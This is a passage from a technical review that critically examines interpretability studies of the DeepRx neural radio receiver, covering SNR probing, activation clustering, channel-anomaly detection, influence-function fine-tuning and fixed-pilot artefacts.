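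The evidence does not show what the output depends on. A quarter of all filters must rank in the bottom quarter on any channel model, so a low rank does not by itself mean that a filter is useless. Ngorima and colleagues also trained networks with fewer filters from scratch, and these lost less than 1 dB of accuracy. This shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but the original network may still use the 232 filters.

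The three new channel models are also fairly mild. Their Doppler shifts run from 300 to 700 Hz, compared with 600 to 1,200 Hz in training, and their delays lie within the training range. A stable ranking under these conditions does not show what the filters compute. Ngorima and colleagues leave it to future probing or ablation to test whether the 743 filters in the middle group respond to Doppler or delay spread.

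### Does the law require such explanations?

Some authors give a legal reason for this research. Tuononen and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act emphasises interpretability. Xiao and colleagues go further. In a table of standards, they list autonomous 6G functions among the Act's high-risk systems and say that these must have human-interpretable outputs. A few years earlier, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in Physical Layer Communication* that wireless communication did not yet require interpretable networks.

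The Act, as adopted in 2024, supports a narrower reading. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Because this duty concerns outputs, an LLR with a documented scale arguably fulfils it without an explanation of the hidden layers. Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness, and error rates on varied channels are more direct evidence of these than an analysis of feature maps would be.

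An ordinary receiver is also unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but a recital describes these as systems that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A base station cannot function without its receiver. Radio equipment might still qualify through EU product law if its neural network served as a safety component and the equipment needed third-party assessment. For most receivers, the better argument for a tested explanation is that it could help engineers predict failures that error rates in simulation do not.

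## DeepRx: how a neural receiver represents signal-to-noise ratio

DeepRx has no input for the noise variance, yet its LLRs have about the right size over a wide range of SNR. Two linked studies by researchers at Nokia and the University of Eastern Finland looked for the SNR in DeepRx's activations. In the first, Tuononen and colleagues trained a probe to predict the SNR from the activations. In the second, *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), Tuononen, Vu and colleagues grouped inputs by the activations they produce and compared the groups with the physical conditions of the link. Both studies found that the activations are strongly related to the SNR. Neither study altered the activations, so they don't show whether the LLRs depend on this relationship.

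### A second network as the probe

For the probing study, Tuononen and colleagues used a small DeepRx with five residual blocks with 64, 64, 32, 32 and 32 feature maps. They simulated 5G signals with Sionna on grids of 192 subcarriers, at SNRs from −10 to 25 dB.

Each residual block normalises its input, sets negative values to zero and applies a convolution, then repeats these three steps. The researchers recorded the activations after each zeroing step, twice per block, and trained a separate probe on each recording to output the SNR of the grid. For the first recording in the first block, which they call B1-PRE, they also trained probes on single feature maps.

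The probe is a deep network with a convolutional layer, four residual blocks and four fully connected layers. The researchers train it to minimise the mean squared error between the predicted and true SNR, and they treat a low error as a sign that the activations contain much information about the SNR.

The middle layers gave the lowest errors. Errors varied more among the feature maps within B1-PRE than among the layers, and maps 46 and 57 did much worse than the rest. The mean squared error for map 57 was about ten times that for map 20, so its typical error was about three times as large. Even so, map 57 contains some information about the SNR if its probe's mean squared error is below 35²/12, or about 102 dB². That is the error from always predicting 7.5 dB, the middle of the range, which is the best a probe could do with no information.

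The results were similar across ten splits of the data. Tuononen and colleagues take this as a sign that the findings reflect the model and not the data, and expect them to hold under other channel conditions. The splits cannot be used to test that expectation because they all came from the same simulation.

An appendix also reports stable results over ten random initialisations, which it describes as repeated training of DeepRx itself. This is puzzling for single feature maps, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have the same content in map 57. Agreement map by map makes sense only if the researchers kept DeepRx fixed and retrained the probe.

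### The failed baseline and the skewed errors

Tuononen and colleagues present the probe's accuracy as a substitute for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. As a baseline, they tried to estimate the mutual information directly with the KSG estimator, which uses the distances between each sample and its five nearest neighbours. The estimate is high if grids with similar activations also have similar SNRs.

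Such distances become uninformative when each sample has many dimensions, because all samples are then about equally far apart. At B1-PRE a single grid produces 64 × 14 × 192, or 172,032, activation values. The researchers compressed the activations with principal component analysis, keeping 95% of the variance, but the estimates stayed at or near zero. They then compressed the activations of the output block further with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it in fewer dimensions. The estimate rose steadily with the number of dimensions they kept. At ten dimensions it broke down, giving negative entropies, which are impossible.

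The probe predicts the SNR successfully, so the true mutual information cannot be close to zero. The comparison therefore shows that this estimator is unsuitable for DeepRx's activations, but it does not support the probe's ranking of the layers. A linear probe, or the same deep probe on the raw grid, would have been a more useful baseline for that ranking.

The 1,000 test grids with the largest errors, about 31% of the test set, accounted for over 80% of the probe's total squared error. Tuononen and colleagues conclude that a few grids have a disproportionate influence and might deserve special attention. But if the errors were Gaussian with the same spread for every grid, the worst 31% would still account for 79% of the total, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The largest single error is a better sign of unusual grids. It typically made up around 1% of the total, whereas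 Gaussian errors on a test set of this size would give about 0.4%. So there may be some outliers, but the 80% figure is weak evidence for them. A better test would be whether the same grids are hard for every probe.

### What the raw grid already reveals

A probe could estimate the noise variance σ² quite accurately from neighbouring pilots, without any computation by DeepRx. If every second subcarrier in one time slot holds a pilot of unit power, the least-squares channel estimates at two neighbouring pilots are h₁ + n₁ and h₂ + n₂, where h is the channel and n is the noise. Since h₁ and h₂ are nearly equal, the difference between the estimates is mostly noise, with a variance of 2σ². The 192 subcarriers and two antennas provide 96 separate pairs. Averaging the squared differences over these pairs and halving the result gives σ² to within about 10%, or 0.4 dB. The method is less accurate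 at high SNR, where the change in the channel between neighbouring pilots is no longer small compared with the noise.

A convolutional probe could easily learn these steps itself. Tuononen and colleagues do not report testing a probe on the raw input or on an untrained network, the two controls that would separate what the probe computes from what DeepRx computes.

The middle layers of a receiver that produces good LLRs must contain some information about the SNR, because the network computes the LLRs from those layers and the average size of the LLRs roughly indicates the SNR.

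The ranking of the layers cannot be a ranking of total information, because a middle layer is computed from the received grid and cannot contain more information about the SNR than the grid does. If the probe does better on a middle layer, the network has probably put the SNR into a form that is easier for this probe to decode. For example, it might have suppressed the transmitted symbols, which make the noise harder to detect. The recordings may also be incomplete. Each residual block has a shortcut that carries its input past the convolutions, and values that the zeroing step removes from B1-PRE can survive on this shortcut and reappear in later layers.

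The name B1 is also slightly misleading, because Tuononen and colleagues' more detailed description of the network lists a preprocessing stage, two ordinary convolutions and three residual blocks before it. If the probed network had the same front end, each cell at B1 could already draw on about 20 subcarriers on either side and on every time slot. The probing study would then have no measurements from the earlier layers, where a noise estimate would most naturally begin.

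### Could DeepRx do without maps 46 and 57?

Tuononen and colleagues suggest that removing the two weak feature maps might make the network smaller without harming performance, but they did not try this. The follow-up study also mentions pruning as a possible use of the probe, but says it did not explore this experimentally.

Poor prediction of the SNR is a doubtful reason to remove a feature map, because a receiver also needs the phase of the channel and evidence about each symbol. For example, a map that held clean estimates of the transmitted symbols at every SNR would look much the same at 5 dB as at 20 dB. A probe for SNR would fail on this map, but the receiver would still depend heavily on it.

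The missing experiment is to set maps 46 and 57 to their average values, measure the BER and the sizes of the LLRs at several SNRs, and repeat this for random pairs of maps. The researcher would also have to decide whether to alter the shortcut around the block. If a map is mostly negative before the zeroing step, B1-PRE contains little of it, but the shortcut still carries all of it. Changing the map only at B1-PRE could then leave the BER unchanged even if later layers use the map heavily.

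### Delay spread and speed

In an appendix to the clustering study, Tuononen and colleagues used the same kind of probe to look for delay spread and the phone's speed. Both attempts failed. The probes' errors kept falling on their training data but levelled off or rose on new grids. For delay spread, the predictions stayed close to the average value, whatever the input. The researchers conclude that DeepRx's activations probably contain no directly readable information about either quantity.

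The failure gives some reassurance about the SNR result, because it shows that a deep probe cannot predict every property of the link. It is less informative about DeepRx. The researchers offer a physical explanation for the delay-spread result. The simulated signal occupies 5.76 MHz, so the receiver cannot separate echoes less than about 174 nanoseconds apart, which leaves an uncertainty of about 50 nanoseconds. But the delay spreads in the simulation ranged from 10 to 300 nanoseconds, so always guessing the average of 155 would give a typical error of 84 nanoseconds. A probe with an uncertainty of 50 nanoseconds should still have done better than that.

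Delay spreads of 10 and 300 nanoseconds, the extremes of the range, are also easy to tell apart in the frequency domain. Two equally strong paths must arrive 20 nanoseconds apart to give a delay spread of 10 nanoseconds, and their relative phase then changes by only about 41 degrees across the whole band. For 300 nanoseconds they must arrive 600 nanoseconds apart, and the phase makes about three and a half full turns, which produces several peaks and nulls. At moderate SNR, this difference would be clear in the raw channel estimate at the pilots, so a probe trained on the raw grid would be informative here too. If it succeeded where the probe on DeepRx's activations failed, DeepRx would probably have discarded the delay spread or put it in a form that is hard to read. If both failed, the fault would lie with the probe or its training.

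The negative result for speed is easier to believe because DeepRx processes each half-millisecond grid with no memory of earlier ones. Conventional receivers estimate the Doppler spread from tens of successive grids, as Tuononen and colleagues point out.

DeepRx might represent the SNR but not delay spread or speed partly because the LLR formula, 2hy/σ², contains the noise variance but neither of the other two. Delay spread and speed affect how widely a receiver should average its pilots, which a network could determine locally by comparing neighbouring pilots, without computing one number for the whole grid.

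### Grouping inputs by their activations

The clustering study starts from the activations, whereas the probing study tested for a variable chosen in advance, the SNR. The clustering study builds on Neural Activation Patterns, a method that Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski proposed in 2022 for image networks. The method groups inputs that produce similar activations across a whole layer, and the researcher then looks for what the inputs in each group have in common. Tuononen and colleagues hoped to find groups of grids that DeepRx processes similarly, and to describe them by SNR, delay spread, speed and channel model.

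They ran 40,000 simulated grids through the small DeepRx and changed most steps of the original method. Their version first rescales every feature map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the whole data set, so that maps with large values don't dominate the comparison.

Next, it summarises the distribution of values in each map. For one grid, a map has 14 × 192 = 2,688 values. The method centres a narrow Gaussian curve on each value, with a width of about 0.21 standard deviations, and averages the curves to estimate the distribution. It then records the estimate's height at ten evenly spaced points between −2.576 and 2.576, a range that would contain 99% of a normal distribution. B1-PRE has 64 maps, so it yields 640 numbers per grid. The original method keeps only each map's average, which gives 64 numbers.

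The revised method then measures how different two grids are by the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, this distance is

D = √(½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m))

The distance is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it can never exceed 0.83. For example, if a map takes low values in 60% of the cells for one grid and 40% for another, and high values in the rest, the distance is 0.14. If the shares are 90% and 10%, it is 0.61. The original method uses straight-line distance instead.

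Finally, an algorithm called HDBSCAN finds clusters, which are regions where many grids lie close together, separated by emptier space. It links all the grids into a tree by their distances, then removes the links one by one, starting with the longest, which splits the tree into smaller groups. A group counts as a cluster only if it has a chosen minimum number of members. Grids that drop out of every group remain unclustered. The user also chooses which level of the tree to keep. The "leaf" setting selects the smallest groups, at the tips of the tree, while "excess of mass" favours groups that stay together over a wide range of distances.

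### One large cluster

The original method, with the settings Bäuerle and colleagues recommended (leaf selection and at least five members per cluster), left between 59% and 97% of the grids unclustered, depending on the layer and the number of grids. The share rose as the researchers added grids. Their revised method did not help, and at B1-PRE it left 98% of all 40,000 grids unclustered.

Excess-of-mass selection reduced this share, but most of the grids then fell into a single cluster. With a minimum cluster size of five, the original method produced three clusters, containing 38,373, 7 and 6 grids. The revised method produced eight clusters, the largest with 33,063 grids and the next largest with 14. In both cases, the SNR in the large cluster averaged about 7.5 dB, with a standard deviation of 10.1 dB. SNRs drawn uniformly from −10 to 25 dB have the same mean and standard deviation,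 so the large cluster is just a sample of the whole data set.

Tuononen and colleagues describe their version as generally more stable than the original, but their results for B1-PRE are mixed. The table shows the share of grids left unclustered under excess-of-mass selection.

| Minimum cluster size | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 17.2% |
| 7 | 27.5% | 55.3% |
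| 9 | 21.6% | 61.6% |
| 11 | 22.3% | 46.4% |
| 13 | 93.7% | 46.5% |

The original method has one very large jump, at a minimum size of 13, but the revised method is also sensitive to changes in the minimum when it is small. Raising the minimum from three to seven grids, out of 40,000, increases the revised method's unclustered share from under 1% to more than half. Real groups of hundreds or thousands of grids would not disappear after such a small change.

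Compressing the activations with UMAP before clustering made the results worse. In the output block, it increased the number of clusters from 139 to 1,176. The researchers could relate the original 139 clusters to the low and high ends of the SNR range, but they found no physical meaning in the 1,176 and suspect that UMAP had split a continuous region. When they skipped the summary step and clustered raw activations, every grid remained unclustered, and one run at B1-PRE had not finished after 341 hours.

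Distinct groups were perhaps never likely. The simulation drew SNR, delay spread and Doppler shift evenly from continuous ranges, so no gap separates low from high SNR, and the formulas of a classical receiver don't change abruptly at any SNR. If DeepRx's activations vary smoothly with SNR, the grids form a continuous band, without the emptier space that the clustering algorithm uses to separate groups. The constellation would be a better candidate for a discrete concept, because a receiver must treat QPSK and 16-QAM differently, but every grid in the study used 16-QAM. Continuity may not fully explain the result, however, because 73% to 95% of images also remained unclustered when the researchers applied the original method to a standard image network, whose training categories are discrete.

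### A curve ordered by SNR

To view the activations without clustering them, Tuononen and colleagues projected them onto a plane with UMAP and coloured each point by its physical parameters. With the original summaries, the points at B1-PRE formed a single curved band along which the SNR changed gradually. With the revised summaries, they formed two bands that merged at low SNR. The researchers attribute some of the variation at high SNR to the channel model. Half of the grids came from a model with a line of sight and half from one without, a difference that strong noise would plausibly hide. Delay spread caused only minor deviations. In deeper layers, unsummarised activations also formed a continuous shape ordered by SNR.

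The UMAP projection supports the probing result. UMAP received no SNR values, so the ordering cannot come from a powerful model that learned to extract them. Grids with similar SNRs have similar activations. The projection is less reliable about overall shape, because UMAP is designed to preserve each point's neighbours rather than the distances between remote points, and it can bend or split a region. The length of the band, its curvature and the gap between its two branches may therefore be artefacts of the projection. Confirming the branches would require measuring distances in the original 640 dimensions.

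The summaries at B1-PRE are also biased towards the SNR. They keep the distribution of each map's values but discard their positions in the grid. The transmitted bits and the channel's phase vary from cell to cell, so summarising over 2,688 cells removes most of their effect. The SNR is the same throughout a grid and affects every cell, so it is likely to stand out in these summaries whether or not the network makes any special use of it.

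Tuononen and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that DeepRx has learned that noise degrades a signal gradually, a fact built into the design of classical receivers. But the same curve might appear in an untrained network. If the simulation varied the SNR by changing only the noise, the total received power also changed, and random filters would pass this change on to their outputs. Projecting the activations of an untrained DeepRx, as well as the raw grids, would show how much of the ordering comes from training.

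### Detecting an unfamiliar channel

The researchers also looked for a practical use for the clusters. If the clusters cover the activations that familiar channels produce, activations from an unfamiliar channel should fall outside them. The researchers simulated an unfamiliar channel with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, more than three times the longest in DeepRx's training. The familiar grids had delay spreads of at most 300 nanoseconds.

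In the first version of the paper, the original method assigned 15.6% of the unfamiliar grids to a cluster, while the revised method assigned only two of them. The original method assigned 91.8% of the familiar grids, and the revised method assigned 79.0%. Tuononen and colleagues take the stronger separation between familiar and unfamiliar grids as evidence that their clustering is better and handles uncertainty better.

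If every grid outside the clusters is flagged as unfamiliar, the original method catches 84.4% of the unfamiliar grids and wrongly flags 8.2% of the familiar ones. The revised method catches practically all the unfamiliar grids but wrongly flags 21.0% of the familiar ones. The average of the accuracies on unfamiliar and familiar grids is almost the same for both methods, at 88% for the original and 89.5% for the revised one.

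Much of the difference may come from how tight each method's boundary is. With the settings used for this test, the original method clustered 96% of the grids used to build its clusters, and the revised method clustered 83%. A method that excludes more of its own data will also exclude more unfamiliar grids. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same rate of false alarms. It should also include a simpler detector, because nearly all the clustered grids in each case belong to one cluster, so the test depends on the outer edge of that cluster and hardly at all on any concepts inside it.

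Either alarm would be impractical if it reacted to single grids. A base station that received a grid every half-millisecond would get about 160 false alarms per second from the original method and 420 from the revised one. The alarm could instead wait until, say, more than half of the last 100 grids lay outside the clusters, which would easily separate a rate of 21% from one of nearly 100%. However, successive grids share much of the same channel, so their false alarms may come in bursts, and only recordings over time could show how long the alarm should wait.

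It is unclear what the detector responds to. A probe could not read delay spread from the activations, yet a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds moved almost every grid out of the clusters. These results are compatible because 1,000 nanoseconds is far outside the range on which the researchers trained the probe. The detector might also be responding to additional interference instead of the delay. With subcarriers 30 kHz apart, the guard between time slots lasts about 2.3 microseconds, and a channel with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds can have echoes that arrive later than that and interfere with the next slot.

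The near-perfect result at low SNR also needs an explanation. The unfamiliar grids covered the same range of SNRs as the familiar ones, so in about 29% of them the noise was stronger than the signal. Such noise should hide most of the channel's structure, as it seems to do where the two branches of the curve merge. Summaries over thousands of cells may be sensitive enough to reveal the structure anyway, or the two sets of grids may differ in some unintended way, such as scaling. Measuring the detection rate at each SNR would help to decide between these explanations.

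The test covered one kind of unfamiliar channel, and Tuononen and colleagues call for a wider evaluation. Work in medical imaging suggests that the results could differ for other kinds. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images, scaled by the normal variation in each direction. The study added artificial marks to held-out images and tested detection at every depth of an 18-layer image network. The best depth depended on the kind of mark, and the last hidden layer did comparatively badly. Weighting the layers to suit one kind of mark could make another harder to detect. Similarly, a layer that reveals long echoes might not reveal fast motion or interference from a neighbouring cell.

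DeepRx may decode some unfamiliar grids, meaning those outside the clusters, without trouble, and it can fail on familiar ones when the noise is strong. The clusters also do not represent the receiver's own training data, because the researchers trained DeepRx on two urban channel models and built the clusters from two others. An operator would want to know whether an alarm predicts errors beyond those that the SNR already explains, which requires comparing the BER inside and outside the clusters at equal SNR.

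### Monitoring from outside the network

An operator could respond to such an alarm by switching to a classical receiver, but deciding when to switch does not require access to DeepRx's activations. *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider* (Obeed and Jian, 2025) trains a separate network to choose between a traditional and a neural receiver from the characteristics of the received OFDM block. Predicting which receiver will do better is closer to what an operator needs than detecting an unfamiliar channel. But the selector is also a trained network, so it too may choose badly on channels that its training data did not cover.

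Retraining a receiver on live signals can also make it worse, so an operator could save the earlier weights and restore them when performance declines. Failed parity checks in the error-correcting code already reveal when a block contains errors. The operator could also run a classical receiver on the same grid from time to time and compare the LLRs. An alarm based on activations would have to improve on these checks, perhaps by giving a warning before blocks start to fail or by identifying the cause. The clustering experiment did not test whether activations can be used to distinguish a long echo from a faulty update, which call for different remedies.

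## DeepRx: tracing bit errors back to training data

When DeepRx gets many bits of a signal wrong, the cause may be in its training data. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate how the loss on one test signal would change if one training signal counted slightly more in training. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the technique to neural networks. *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (Tuononen, Penttinen and Hautamäki, 2025) applied it to DeepRx and then trained the receiver a little further on the signals estimated to be most helpful.

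### Giving one training signal more weight

The direct way to measure a training signal's effect is to retrain the network without it. Doing this for each of 800,000 signals would take 800,000 training runs, so Koh and Liang instead calculate the effect of a very small change in a signal's weight in the training loss.

Training ideally ends at a point where the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero. Giving one training signal a small extra weight ε adds εg to this gradient, where g is the gradient of the loss on that signal alone. The parameters then have to move by some amount d to bring the total back to zero. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, gives the change in gradient that a move causes, so Hd + εg = 0 and d = −εH⁻¹g. If t is the gradient of the loss on the test signal, the move changes that loss by about tᵀd.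 Dividing by ε gives the influence:

I = −tᵀH⁻¹g

A negative influence means extra weight on the training signal would lower the test loss, so the signal is helpful, while a positive influence means the signal is harmful. Some papers use the opposite signs, including *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language.

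Suppose a network has two parameters, and the average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. Let g = (2, 1) and t = (1, 1). Then H⁻¹g = (0.5, 2) and I = −2.5. The second parameter contributes most of this, although its gradient is half as large, because changing it adds little to the loss on the other training signals. Koh and Liang call the effect of these other signals "resistance". Removing one of n training signals corresponds to ε = −1/n, so with 800,000 signals, an influence of −2.5 predicts that the test loss will rise by only about 3 millionths.

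### Correcting for outliers

A training signal with a very large gradient strongly influences almost every test signal. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured this on a small image network. They picked the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, and these 50,000 picks included only 4,869 different images. The network assigned the correct class of these images an average probability of just 0.51, so many were unusual or mislabelled.

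They correct for this by dividing the influence by a measure of how much the training example changes the model as a whole. Tuononen and colleagues chose a version called ℓ-relative influence, in which the divisor is √(gᵀH⁻¹g). If a signal's gradient grows tenfold, its ordinary influence also grows tenfold, but its relative influence stays the same. With relative influence, Barshan and colleagues obtained about 26,000 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. In a receiver's training set, grids in which noise overwhelms the signal are perhaps the most likely to need this correction.

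Tuononen and colleagues write the divisor as the square root of a signal's influence on itself. Under their sign convention, that influence is normally negative, so it has no real square root. Their code presumably uses the positive version, as Barshan and colleagues do.

### Why the inverse Hessian needs an approximation

DeepRx has about 1.2 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.4 trillion entries and would fill nearly 6 terabytes. The Hessian may also have no exact inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the loss of a deep network is flat in some directions, which makes the Hessian non-invertible.

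However, a computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix. The Arnoldi method, which *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) introduced for this purpose, uses such products to find the directions of largest curvature. Within those directions, inverting the Hessian only requires dividing by each curvature. Tuononen and colleagues searched a space of 200 dimensions and kept 40 directions. This took about 2.4 million products, equivalent to three passes over the training data.

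The choice of directions seems backwards, since a large curvature becomes a small number in the inverse. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it very curious that the method works better this way. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* also tried the directions with the smallest curvatures, and found this much slower and not competitive.

Tuononen and colleagues stopped at 40 directions because each further one reduced an upper bound on the error by less than 4%. The remaining directions may still matter together, since another 23 would halve the bound if each reduced it by 3%. The scores compare gradients in only 40 of 1.2 million directions, and nobody has shown that the same training signals would rank highest if the calculation included more.

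### Three steps of extra training

Tuononen and colleagues trained DeepRx on 799,968 simulated grids and kept 41,112 others for evaluation. They also trained a copy on about 200,000 grids. To find a target, they compared DeepRx on each evaluation grid with a genie-aided receiver, which is given the true channel, and calculated the relative gap

(BER of DeepRx − BER of genie) / BER of genie

They considered only grids on which the genie-aided receiver had a bit error rate of at least 0.1%, because errors at that level can already cause problems for a practical decoder. They chose the grid with the largest gap as the target. They then scored all the training grids, kept the 50 most helpful and trained DeepRx for three more steps, drawing 24 of the 50 at each step. The learning rate was one fiftieth of the maximum in the original training.

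With the full training set, this reduced the gap by 47.8% (plus or minus 8.5) over ten random seeds, while three steps on random training grids reduced it by 13.9% (plus or minus 19.5). For example, if the genie-aided receiver had a BER of 0.2% and DeepRx had a BER of 0.5%, training on the selected grids would lower DeepRx's BER to about 0.36%, and training on random grids would lower it to about 0.46%.

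The difference is too large to attribute to the random seeds. But all the seeds were tested on the same target grid, which Tuononen and colleagues also used to choose the learning rate and the kind of influence score. The table shows the percentage reduction in the gap for every score they tried. "BER" means the test gradient came from a smooth approximation of the bit error rate, and "cross-entropy" means it came from the training loss. The θ-relative score divides by the size of H⁻¹g, and Newfluence divides by one plus the grid's influence on itself.

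| Score | BER, 200,000 grids | BER, 800,000 grids | Cross-entropy, 200,000 grids | Cross-entropy, 800,000 grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 16.3 ± 11.5 | 25.2 ± 14.5 | 68.3 ± 7.3 | 11.3 ± 41.9 |
| Newfluence | 50.2 ± 10.6 | 13.5 ± 17.9 | 46.4 ± 16.2 | 22.2 ± 6.9 |
| θ-relative | 57.5 ± 10.1 | 37.4 ± 13.9 | 58.9 ± 8.3 | 10.4 ± 13.6 |
| ℓ-relative | 64.4 ± 13.1 | 35.2 ± 10.1 | 65.6 ± 13.5 | 47.8 ± 8.5 |

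Which score works best depends on the size of the training set. Classic influence with cross-entropy performed best with 200,000 grids, but with 800,000 it did slightly worse than random selection and varied greatly between seeds. With the larger set, three of the eight scores failed to beat random selection, and the average reduction over all eight was about 25%. The 47.8% figure is the best of eight results on one grid, so it probably overstates what the method would achieve on a new target.

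On the other evaluation grids, chosen and random training grids had similar effects. Both improved the BER of the receiver trained on 200,000 grids and worsened that of the receiver trained on 800,000. This suggests that the 50 chosen grids help the target specifically and are not just good training data in general. With the second receiver, however, an operator who repaired one signal this way would somewhat worsen the BER on the others.

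### Where the method stopped working

The advantage over random selection disappeared after about fifteen steps, when both receivers had the same BER on the target. The scores were computed for the network before the extra training, and they become less accurate as the parameters change. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), from which Tuononen and colleagues took the idea of brief fine-tuning, found the same decay in a language model and an image network. DeepRx may also have started to overfit to the 50 grids, since fifteen steps use each one about seven times. Recomputing the scores every few steps would distinguish between these causes.

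Harmful grids were no use. Tuononen and colleagues tried to undo their effect by training the receiver to increase its loss on them, and this wrecked the receiver. That is not very surprising, because the formula concerns a slightly smaller weight for a grid, whereas increasing the loss has no natural stopping point. A harmful grid also need not be faulty, since the simulator supplied the correct bits. "Harmful" only means that fitting the grid moves the parameters in a direction that is worse for the target. Researchers studying image classifiers can sometimes correct a harmful example's label, but a DeepRx grid has thousands of labels, and there is no obvious way to choose which to change.

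With five targets at once, the chosen grids only matched random ones on the targets and did consistently worse on the other evaluation grids. These runs lasted fifteen steps. With a single target, the advantage had already disappeared by then, so the runs cannot show whether stopping earlier would have helped. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that the formula also becomes less reliable when many training examples change weight together. The five targets may instead have needed incompatible changes.

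### Does the fine-tuning confirm the scores?

Tuononen and colleagues write that influence analysis "reveals which training samples drive bit predictions". This means that DeepRx would decode the target differently if those grids had counted for less in its training. The fine-tuning experiment instead tests whether training the already trained model further on the grids helps.

An ordinary training step moves the parameters along −g, so it changes the test loss in proportion to −tᵀg, which does not involve the Hessian. In the two-parameter example, the training signal with g = (2, 1) has an influence of −2.5 and another with g = (4, 0) has an influence of −1, so the first ranks higher by influence. But tᵀg is 3 for the first and 4 for the second, so a plain training step on the second would reduce the test loss more. The optimiser in the study also rescales its steps, which complicates the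 comparison, but ranking the grids by tᵀg is still an obvious baseline. It takes much less computation, and if it worked as well, including the Hessian would not have improved the ranking.

Tuononen and colleagues also tried steps along −H⁻¹g, for which the influence formula directly predicts a lower test loss. These steps were more stable but brought negligible gains, possibly because of the step size or the approximate Hessian. The part of the experiment that succeeded has less direct support from influence theory.

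Random selection is also a weak baseline because it uses no information about the target, whereas calculating t requires the target's transmitted bits. An engineer who has those bits could train on the target itself, or on training grids with the same SNR and delay spread. Outperforming these alternatives would be better evidence that influence scores are worth computing.

Testing the claim about the past directly would mean reducing the weight of the 50 grids, retraining, and comparing the change in the target's loss with the prediction. Koh and Liang ran such a test on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) cites several studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks its scores by resuming training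 from a saved state with the data in the same order. It finds that their validity depends on the training recipe, but there is no such check for DeepRx.

Influence scores may still estimate how DeepRx would respond to something closer to fine-tuning than to retraining from scratch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that a common variant approximates how a trained network would respond to a change in one example's weight if it had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. The result applies only loosely to DeepRx because it assumes a modified Hessian without negative curvature.

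### From a score to a reason

An influence score links a failure to training data but does not describe any computation inside DeepRx. It therefore supports none of the four claims about a network's internals, which range from the network containing a quantity to it following an algorithm on new channels. Each grid is an array of complex numbers, so even a perfectly accurate list of 50 grids would not show an engineer what they have in common.

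The list would suggest a cause if the grids shared a physical condition with the target. For example, if the target and most of the 50 grids had unusually long echoes, the engineer could suspect that DeepRx was trained on too few examples with long echoes. Tuononen and colleagues do not report this comparison in the paper or its appendix, nor do they give the SNR, speed or delay spread of the selected grids or the target. They say that influence functions can show which training subsets or subcarriers most affect predictions, and cite a master's thesis by Penttinen.

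The check would be easy because the simulator sets all these values. If the training grids' SNRs are spread evenly over 35 dB, about nine of any 50 random grids will lie within 3 dB of the target. Finding 40 in that range would clearly indicate that the scores track the noise level. But similar noise may produce similar gradients whatever the receiver's weakness is, so it would be more informative to compare the grids with others at the same SNR and see whether they also share a delay spread or speed.

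The engineer could then simulate new grids with the suspected condition and fine-tune on them. If the new grids helped the target as much as the original 50, the condition would explain the benefit. If they did not, the explanation would have to be something else the 50 grids share. If the 50 grids share no condition, the scores could still be used to choose training data.

Such a reason would still concern the training data rather than the network's computation, but influence scores might also help explain that computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites work on a transformer trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic, in which influence reflected which examples relied on the same internal circuit. Grids with high mutual influence could therefore be good candidates for activation patching.

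The formula also works for quantities other than a test loss. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), t is the gradient of a score for one component of a language model, so the result shows which training examples strengthened that component. For DeepRx, the score could measure how strongly a group of feature maps scales the LLRs with the noise level, but someone would first have to find feature maps that do this.

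## Pilots and subcarriers: which inputs a network depends on

Influence functions link a receiver's errors to its training data. Researchers can also change a network's input, for example by sending different pilots or adding noise to individual subcarriers, and measure how the output changes. These input tests don't require access to the activations, and they can show that part of a receiver's accuracy comes from a quirk of the simulation.

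Tasin and Al-Imran describe such a case in *Fixed pilot sequences can overstate the gains of learned MIMO-OFDM receivers*. They trained receivers on simulated links that used the same pilot sequence in every grid, then tested them with other sequences.

### How an amplifier distorts the pilots

A transmitter's power amplifier is most efficient close to saturation, where its output can hardly grow any further, but there it compresses the strongest parts of the signal. The study's main amplifier model multiplies a signal of amplitude ρ by (1 + ρ⁴)^(−1/4) and adds a small phase shift. This reduces an amplitude of 0.5 by 1.5%, an amplitude of 1 by 16%, and an amplitude of 2 by about half. OFDM is particularly vulnerable to this distortion because its many subcarriers occasionally add up to a high peak, and the distortion of each peak spreads over all subcarriers.

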